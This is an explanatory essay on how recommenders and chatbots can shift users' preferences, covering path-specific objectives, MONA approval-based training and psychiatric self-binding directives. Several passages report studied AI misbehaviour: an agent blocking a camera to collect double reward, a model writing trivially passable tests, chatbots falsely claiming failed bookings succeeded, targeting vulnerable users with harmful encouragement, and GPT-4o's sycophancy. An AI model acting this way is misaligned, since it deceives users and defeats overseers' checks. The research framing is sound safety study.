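Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that a system will behave myopically. Engineers often train several versions of a system and keep the ones that perform best, and this selection can reward effects that each version's training doesn't account for. Krueger and colleagues studied an automated form called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. After every few steps, the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then slightly alters settings such as how fast each one learns. By the time the program compares them, a learner may already have benefited from its own earlier actions. Selection can therefore favour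 a learner that gives up immediate reward for more reward later, even if its own training doesn't count the later reward.

In the first of two very simple tests for this, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the sum of its squared errors. Zero is the best guess for both. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces the loss at the next step. A myopic learner should never do this, because it minimizes only its current loss.

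The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the present step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the learner is giving up present reward for future reward.

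Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but learners that went through selection often failed, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to behave far-sightedly, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread.

Some learners failed even when selection took place after every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off between rounds. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and earlier behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so it is already receiving the benefit, and selection favours its current behaviour as if that had produced the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a single learner without selection. Q-learning with γ = 0 ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs under starting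 conditions chosen to make failure possible.

To see what this might mean for recommenders, the researchers simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always made that type of user more interested in its topic, so some drift was certain. Users also visited more often if they liked what they saw. The recommenders were small neural networks trained only to predict the next click. To test whether selection would add to the drift, in one condition the program replaced the least accurate of 20 recommenders with a copy of the most accurate every ten steps.

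Across 20 pairs of runs, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left. Better accuracy could explain some of this, since an accurate recommender shows people more of the same topics. But among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection was still associated with more drift when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and with less drift below that level. This suggests that only fairly capable learners learn to improve their scores by causing drift.

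Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The program keeps many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve the copy it is in, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit and does better in selection. In the two tests, context swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. No Q-learner ended up mostly cooperating.

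In the simulated news site, context swapping made no significant difference to drift when selection was in use. The researchers think it is unsuited to this setting because the copies of the site began with identical users but then diverged, so behaviour that worked in one copy no longer worked in the next. Real people differ from the start, so a company that rotated its recommenders among groups of users would probably have the same problem.

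### How far ahead recommenders look today

According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, companies typically still optimize their recommenders for immediate feedback such as clicks. Using reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean optimizing over a longer horizon. The paper argues that OneRec, a recommender already in use, learns to agree with a separate model that scores items rather than to maximize long-term reward.

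Conversely, a system that chooses one item at a time can have a long horizon if the number it predicts covers a long period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender in 2016, which chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. Suppose engineers repeatedly carry out these steps:

1. They train a model to predict the total watch time that will follow each possible recommendation.
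2. They release a recommender that always picks the video with the highest prediction.
3. They record how long people watch and retrain the model on the new records.

In the first round, the predictions are based on the old recommender choosing the rest of the session. After retraining, they are based on the new recommender's choices, so the next version can learn to begin sequences that only the new recommender would complete. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the best guide to a recommender's horizon may be the longest period covered by any metric it optimizes. They add that poor predictions, changing audiences and later filtering may weaken the effect in practice.

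*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, added rewards for later behaviour to models that rank images. They first looked for early signs that someone would become a regular user. Among people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks, about 4 per cent went on to be active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. Saving images and exploring topics in depth predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not, once the researchers allowed for how many images people had seen.

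The engineers then rewarded recommendations that led to saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. They penalized images that people opened and left almost at once, and gave extra weight to images that people engaged with even though they had shown no similar interest before. In live experiments, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent, and weekly users rose by about 0.1 per cent. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

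The penalty for abandoned images suggests a way to reduce clickbait without a long horizon. If disappointment shows up within a second, engineers can count it immediately. The extra weight for unfamiliar images may help people find things they would always have liked, or it may give them new wants, and Pinterest can't tell which from its measures of engagement.

Pinterest also uses a form of selection. Its engineers run a separate search to set how much weight each prediction gets, looking for weights that improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. Each ranking model predicts behaviour within a session, but whether a set of weights is kept depends partly on whether people come back. This resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although Wang and colleagues did not measure whether Pinterest's method changes what users want.

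Researchers are also building recommenders that optimize over longer periods, but the goals they set can be crude. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) measures long-term satisfaction by how long users keep interacting and the total reward they generate. A system could do well on both measures by making people harder to satisfy elsewhere. Pinterest's experience can't show what other companies do. *RecoMind* describes the cost and risk of moving existing systems to reinforcement learning, and these obstacles may keep many systems focused on short-term results for now.

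### Leaving changed preferences out of the calculation

Making a system myopic stops it from planning to change people's preferences, but also removes all its other planning. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method, in which the system still plans ahead but calculates the value of each action as if the action had no effect on people's preferences.

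They explain the method with causal influence diagrams. These are drawings in which arrows run from causes to effects, with separate kinds of node for the system's decisions, its rewards and everything else. A simple diagram for a recommender contains two routes from a decision to reward:

item shown → click now

item shown → preferences → later clicks

A system has a control incentive over something if it could change its total reward by controlling that thing. This is narrower than an influence incentive because it excludes side effects. For a single decision, the diagram allows a control incentive over preferences only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through preferences to reward. The second route above is such a chain, and removing the arrow from "item shown" to "preferences" breaks it.

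Engineers can't remove that arrow from the world, but they can remove it from the calculation. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z(a) the course that preferences would take after action a. If U is the total reward, the two objectives are:

Ordinary objective: U(a, Z(a))

Path-specific objective: U(a, Z(ā))

The path-specific objective counts the clicks that an item brings directly, but evaluates later clicks using Z(ā), the preferences people would have had after the default action ā. The system's choice of action a cannot change Z(ā), so steering preferences cannot improve its performance on this objective.

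Designers can estimate Z(ā) in several ways. The most principled is to simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations. A cruder way is to write down a rule for how preferences usually develop. The simplest is to assume they don't change.

The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because ranking them in a reward function may be impossible or wrong, and a system that sets out to change them can do a lot of damage. A designer who treats beliefs as delicate doesn't have to rank them.

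### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the agent there late, for a small reward. A short path would get it there in time, but a person is blocking the way, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
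|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. By that calculation, the short path would still be blocked after a push, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. The lower reward is intentional, since the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If designers could have included a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent's plan would have scored −1 and the safe agent's plan 1.

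The safe agent does adapt if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When the researchers made it act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. A recommender with the same objective would have no incentive to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist, but if she became one by accident, it could do better on that objective by recommending conspiracy theories to her.

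A system that ignores the effects its actions have through changed preferences also ignores the harms that arise that way. Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific method as similar to their natural-shift objective, which pushes Derek into poetry. A system with that objective also still shows clickbait, even with a longer horizon, because it evaluates later recommendations as if the user had never become disillusioned.

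### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may legitimately try to earn loyalty by serving people well. They trained each recommender as before and changed only the score used for selection. A recommender's chance of being copied now depended on how well it would have done if users' interests had followed the chosen baseline.

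In 100 runs from different random starting points, the method slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. All three ways of setting the baseline gave similar results, though simulating a random policy worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping did worse in the same comparison. It slowed learning and drift at first, but later improved accuracy and ended up increasing drift.

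These calculations were possible because the researchers had written the simulation. No experiment can measure a path-specific effect that unfolds over more than one step without further assumptions, because some variables would have to respond as if the action had been taken and others as if it had not. Outside a simulation, engineers would need a model of how people's preferences respond to the system, which raises the same difficulties as penalizing predicted drift. They would also need to observe those preferences at least partly and draw a causal diagram that includes the important causes.

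Some drift remained in the simulation even with the control incentive removed. Random recommendations also changed users' interests, although a random recommender can't have an incentive. The simulated users became fonder of whatever they saw, and accurate recommenders changed their interests faster by showing them the same topics more often.

### Drift without an incentive

A small imbalance in taste can grow in the same way. Suppose a viewer has a 52 per cent chance of watching a quiz show when offered one, and a 50 per cent chance of watching a documentary. Each offer of a quiz show closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap between her chance of watching one and 100 per cent. A myopic service always offers quiz shows because she is more likely to watch them. After 100 offers, her chance of watching a quiz show has risen to about 82 per cent, while her chance of watching a documentary is still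 50 per cent. A service that plans with the path-specific objective would make the same choices, so her preferences would change under either service even though neither objective rewards the change.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition for safety called stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that don't aim to change it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer. Removing the system's incentive protects a state from deliberate manipulation, but the system may still harm an unstable state by accident.

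Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people already think for themselves under pressure from many directions. This stability has limits, since seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm shifted some political attitudes. Tastes and habits may be less stable because people have less reason to defend them. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case in which serving people well causes the problem. If the content someone finds most interesting would also radicalize her, a system that only tries to interest her will radicalize her.

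No one knows how to prove that a state is stable, although one counterexample can prove that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as a matter of degree that researchers have to study case by case. They also note that several earlier proposals for removing incentives, including context swapping, implicitly depend on stability.

### Both methods in a personal world

To make Ruth's system myopic, a designer must first decide how long a step is. If a step is a minute, the system will never let a cabinet joint split, because a split joint is unpleasant now and teaches her something only later. Her friends will agree with her for the same reason. If a step is a day, the system will still avoid anything that lowers that evening's report, including most of the failures that teach people a craft. If a step is a year, the system can change her preferences in January and collect the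 higher reports by December, so a myopic objective offers no protection with a step this long.

An intermediate planning horizon can encourage difficult lessons without encouraging manipulation, but only if the manipulation takes longer to raise Ruth's total score. Suppose a difficult lesson lowers her report by 1 point today and raises it by 0.2 points on each later day. The lesson raises her total if the system plans at least 7 days ahead. Making her lose interest in cabinetmaking lowers her report by 1 point a day for 10 days and then raises it by 0.5 points a day, so it raises her total only if the system plans at least 31 days ahead. A two-week horizon would therefore favor the lesson but not the manipulation. If the system were better at influencing her and needed only 2 days instead of 10, the manipulation would also raise her total from a horizon of 7 days, and no horizon would favor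 the lesson alone. A system that controls all of someone's surroundings is likely to have such faster ways to influence them.

The company behind the system could also unintentionally restore the long-range incentive. If it runs a million personal worlds and each year copies the settings from those whose occupants stayed longest, it selects settings by their effects over a whole year, even if every system plans only for a day. Rotating the systems among occupants would prevent each one from learning about the person it serves, and personal worlds would differ far more than the copies of the news site did. A designer who relies on myopia therefore has to apply it to every decision about which versions to keep. One alternative is to train the system on one step at a time and have an overseer consider the long-term effects when approving each action.

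A path-specific objective suits Ruth better because it allows some planning. In its most practical form, the system would plan each day as if her tastes would stay the same, then update its record of them the next day. It could adapt if she tired of cabinetmaking, but it would never get credit for causing the change. The designer would still have to decide what else to treat as delicate, meaning that the system gets no credit for changing it. If only her tastes are delicate, the system can score higher by letting her skill decline until simpler pieces satisfy her. If her skill, friendships and expectations are delicate too, the system gets no credit for teaching her a better joint or helping her make a friend, which leaves it little to plan for.

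Beliefs and tastes are least likely to stay stable in a personal world, where one system replaces most of the competing influences that might steady them. Even if Ruth's system gains nothing from changing her, every evening it chooses a programme that suits her, and after a few thousand evenings she may want little else. Researchers could test how serious this is by comparing occupants of worlds run by path-specific systems with occupants of worlds with fixed settings. If the two groups came to want very different things, that would be evidence that adaptation can change people substantially even when the system has no incentive to change them.

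## Rewarding actions that an overseer approves in advance

A myopic system can still pursue long-term benefits if an overseer looks ahead on its behalf. An approval-based objective rewards an action according to how the overseer judges it before anyone sees the results.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, proposed such a system in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* compares this design with a goal-directed agent, which acts to maximize a score for outcomes. If the score is Ruth's satisfaction, a goal-directed agent gains by making her easier to satisfy, whereas an approval-directed agent gains from doing so only if its overseer would approve.

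The overseer's understanding limits what the agent can achieve. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer considers good, so it passes over a brilliant move that the overseer would mistake for a blunder. But Christiano expected an approval-directed agent's failures to be milder. If a tired overseer rates plans carelessly, the agent will act carelessly too, but it won't work against the overseer.

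### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, the system learns to choose the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

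Suppose each step lasts a day. A difficult lesson lowers Ruth's evening report by 1 point, but the overseer expects it to improve her work and adds 3, so the lesson scores 2. Making her joints split until she loses interest in cabinetmaking also lowers that day's report by 1. Her reports would rise a few weeks later, but the score never includes that rise, and an overseer who sees only pointless frustration adds nothing. The plan scores −1 on each day the system tries it, while leaving the workshop alone scores 0.

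A theorem in the paper shows that an ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the present and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. Ruth's tastes next month belong to a later state, so a MONA system gains nothing by changing them. It can still gain by influencing the overseer's opinion of today's action, for example by making a bad plan look promising. The theorem also covers only what this training rewards, so a model that has picked up other aims elsewhere may still act on them.

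### Keeping results out of the approval

The method works only if the overseer's estimate is a forecast. If the overseer scores an action after seeing how it turned out, the approval brings later rewards back into the objective. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without watching what it does next. At the other end of the range, the overseer lets the whole sequence run in the real world and passes the final reward back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

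An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The paper warns that traders may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick. Suppose Ruth's overseer asks a market how satisfied she will be next year. Traders who realize that she would be more content without her craft will bet that a more frustrating workshop would raise her satisfaction. Approval based on that forecast would reward manipulation even though nobody had observed a result. The overseer therefore has to forecast something other than Ruth's later satisfaction, such as whether an action serves the wishes she recorded before she entered.

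### An AI that wrote its own tests

In one of the paper's experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each an input with its expected output. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program and was scored on how many of its own tests the program passed.

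The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using different random seeds. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards how the model learned to write tests.

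An easy test resembles an easily pleased user, because in both cases the system has lowered the standard it must later meet. But the experiment had only two steps and no human user. The researchers also told the model at the start that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, so that training had something to improve. They believe this subtly affected its learning.

Another test used a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent could block a camera, then push in a second box and collect two rewards. Agents that planned further ahead cheated more. But when the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the job at all.

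The approver in that test started from a perfect forecast, which no real overseer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that approver with a model that had learned from examples to recognize good and bad behaviour. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with the perfect approver produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. With Heath's best learned approver, the agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, which probably explains much of the failure.

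### Approval beforehand and satisfaction afterwards

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under MONA, as under other myopic training, a single flattering reply can still win approval from a rater who likes agreement.

The choice of rater therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should take up smoking. If he rates the answer after reading it, it may already have changed his mind. If he rates it a month later, he may have become a smoker and be glad that the chatbot encouraged him. If an overseer judges the proposed answer before the man reads it, the rating comes from someone the answer was not written to please.

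Satisfaction after the fact contains information that no forecast has, such as whether the advice worked. Some researchers have proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate an answer, which could expose flattery that leads to bad results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts, combined with other methods to catch flattery, because rewards based on outcomes bring back the incentive for long-range tricks. Outcomes are an especially poor guide when the action changes the person judging it, as happened with Bob.

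### Singling out two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly updated it on the conversations that got especially good or bad ratings.

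When the chatbot helped users book tickets, its booking tool always failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about harmful habits, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take up the habit. The researchers had set up those users to enjoy the habit and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. They call this setup unrealistic, but it has the same structure as preference drift because the advice changes the person who rates it.

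The researchers then made most users harder to exploit, so that in therapy-style conversations only 2 per cent would reward the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encourage them to do such things, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

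Each therapy conversation consisted of one message and one reply, so a shorter planning horizon would have made no difference. The researchers tried two other safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.
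- They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best everywhere. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

The filter acted like an overseer that could only reject replies. Users' ratings still determined which of the remaining replies the training reinforced, so the chatbot learned to give replies that pleased users and passed the filter. Under an approval-based objective, the overseer's rating is the reward. This removes the pressure to please the user, but the system can still learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

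Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. The study involved no real users, and the researchers claim only that a small minority of people plausibly give feedback like this.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

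Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. The testers could judge the update better than the users because they were examining its behaviour instead of looking for reassurance. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good.

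In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but it would also reward slow changes that leave people content, such as Ruth's loss of interest in her craft. Neither account reports whether the update changed what users wanted, so the episode is evidence about flattery and only indirectly about preference drift.

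Meta has measured the effects of such feedback more closely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to get the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. They then randomly assigned real users to three versions, each answering at least a million prompts.

| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
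|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often react with a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbots learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after the user's greeting. The chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an adaptive system probably has the most influence over what people want.

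A later Meta project avoided training its chatbots directly on such reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and seldom give one to a clarifying question. They used these ratings only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators who compared replies. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the project aimed to increase engagement. One version increased engagement depth by 19.4 per cent. Replacing users with independent judges doesn't protect anyone's preferences if the judges are asked to pick the replies that keep people talking.

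### How much flattery comes from human ratings

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human ratings makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In a simplified case, the reward is g points higher for every agreeing reply than for every correcting one. If p is the chance of agreement before training and β is the strength of the training, the chance afterwards is

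p × exp(βg) ÷ (p × exp(βg) + 1 − p)

With g = 1, a chatbot that initially agreed 30 per cent of the time would agree 54 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 2. One that started at 1 per cent would rise only to about 3 per cent at β = 1. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents any increase. Here it is 1 point, which cancels the advantage. However, applying the penalty requires identifying false beliefs, so it would not cover Ruth's wish to watch another programme, which is neither true nor false.

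Raters' preference for agreement may be modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often because the user was right. When users made unfounded moral claims, visitors to an open website favoured validating replies by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values slightly preferred the less validating ones.

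Models can also flatter users before anyone trains them on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on flattery as they did after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This fits the formula, which predicts little change when the reward barely favours agreement. Removing users' ratings from the objective would leave earlier habits in place, so an overseer would have to actively mark flattery down.

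Personalization adds to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Ruth's system would have a far more detailed profile of her and use it all day.

### An approver for Ruth's world

Ruth could approve each day's plan herself before it starts, but her standards would change along with her preferences. Suppose the system adds one minute of entertainment every four days. After two years she would watch six hours a day instead of three, even though each day's plan looked much like the previous one. MONA doesn't prevent such side-effect drift.

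Approval protects Ruth only if the approver is shielded from the system. The approver should live outside her world, and the system should not choose, contact or learn about them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will rate it. Ruth's world could have several approvers, assigned at random.

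The approver also needs facts directly from the logs. Farquhar and colleagues allow a system to explain an action before the overseer rates it, but note that this can make one-step tricks more likely. A persuasive account of why Ruth needs a harder workshop could be such a trick.

No person could approve everything. If the system makes one decision a minute, a ten-hour day contains 600 decisions, and spending two minutes on each would take 20 hours. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately. In Ruth's world, that might mean:

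| What needs approval | What the approver sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new setting, such as splitting one joint in ten instead of one in twenty | The old and new settings, what each is likely to do to her wants, and the alternatives | Before the change takes effect |
| A day's plan | Hours of craft, company and entertainment, compared with last month and her first month | Each morning |
| Advice from a simulated friend about how she lives | The proposed words and the conversation so far | Before the friend speaks |
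| Permission to continue adapting | An independent assessor's findings, beside the wishes she recorded before entering | Every three months |

A learned approver could handle the daily plans and the friends' advice, with a person checking a random sample. If 1 per cent of the system's decisions were manipulative, a weekly sample of 50 would include at least one about 39 per cent of the time, and eight weeks of samples would include at least one about 98 per cent of the time, though the person would still have to recognize the manipulation. The sample must come from Ruth's own world, because a system that mistreats only 2 per cent of occupants would look fine in a sample drawn mostly from the other 98 per cent.

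The approver should not see Ruth's evening reports. An approver who saw her reported satisfaction rise after each frustrating month in the workshop might gradually learn to approve more frustration, and her later satisfaction would again influence the reward. The approver can use the assessor's findings to refuse the next change or stop the system, but those findings should never change the score of an action the approver has already rated.

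This arrangement would also rule out some good experiences. A strange week in the workshop might lead Ruth to take up boatbuilding and love it, but the system would have no reason to offer her that week unless the approver could see beforehand why it might be worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues consider such losses worth accepting mainly when people can trust neither the measured results nor their own ability to judge the steps along the way. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems. A personal world fits those conditions much better than current systems do, because the system can change how satisfied its occupant is.

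## Giving earlier selves and trusted people a say

An overseer who approves a system's actions in advance needs a standard to judge them by. Ruth's overseer can use the wishes she recorded before she entered her world, but these protect her only if they still count for something after she stops agreeing with them. Since Ruth will not defend those wishes by then, someone else may also have to speak up for them.

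### Ulysses and the nobleman

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to go free. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A person precommits when she acts now to make herself more likely to do later what she now thinks best, usually by removing an option or making it less attractive.

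Ulysses is an easy case because the song soon ends. Once the ship has passed, he wants what he wanted before and is glad his crew ignored him. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a harder case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind, and tells her to think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to consent. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists, so she has to refuse.

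The middle-aged man can make the powerful reply that he will have to live with the result. And if he has changed so much that his wife made her promise to a different person, then the young man was giving away someone else's property. A weaker connection between the two men gives her a better reason to refuse the older one, but it also weakens the young man's right to decide. This binding also looks more reasonable than most because the peasants gain from it whichever man is right, whereas Ruth's wish to go on making cabinets mainly affects her.

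AI assistants can face a similar conflict over small things. In an example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice wants to eat well and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction has no effect if the assistant always follows the latest one, but always following the first risks locking her into an earlier preference.

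### Directives written before an illness

Some psychiatric patients already bind their later selves. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person writes down how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes too ill to decide. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient can also use a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, to consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. She and a member of her treatment team both sign it, and she can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

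Many people who might need a self-binding directive like the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people in the UK who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to hold even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness; 77 per cent said yes, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent said no.

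The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 participants gave. Among supporters, 89 per cent wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Among opponents, 40 per cent wrote that their thinking is still valid when they are unwell, and about half raised practical problems, such as how to draft or carry out a directive.

Experience of involuntary detention did not seem to reduce support for self-binding. Of the 193 people who had been detained, 85 per cent supported it, compared with 80 per cent of the others (percentages calculated from the published counts). One respondent agreed with the idea when looking back on a detention, but added that "my views were very different at the time due to my illness".

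This evidence has large gaps. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and supporters may have been more likely to reply. The survey measured only attitudes, so it can't show how often patients try to revoke a directive or whether they approve of it after it has taken effect. The closest evidence on later approval comes from a small body of research on involuntary treatment in general. Gergel and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of patients in this research later thought their treatment was justified, though many others presumably did not.

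There is more evidence about the effects of ordinary directives. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites one meta-analysis in which directives reduced involuntary commitments by 25 per cent, and another in which a broader group of advance statements, including crisis plans, reduced them by 23 per cent. An older review, *Psychiatric Advance Directives, a Possible Way to Overcome Coercion and Promote Empowerment* (Khazaal, Manghi and colleagues, 2014), found mixed results. These figures don't isolate the effect of a clause that the patient can't revoke. Uptake is also limited, although the idea is popular.

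Severe episodes of bipolar disorder usually end, and a patient who has recovered can judge whether her directive served her and rewrite it before the next episode. With preference drift, Ruth may never go back to her earlier tastes. She also isn't ill, and she can reason as well as she did before she came to prefer television. When a directive is supposed to take effect early in an episode, doctors already find it hard to establish that the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Ruth would still have that capacity, so a directive that required its loss would never take effect.

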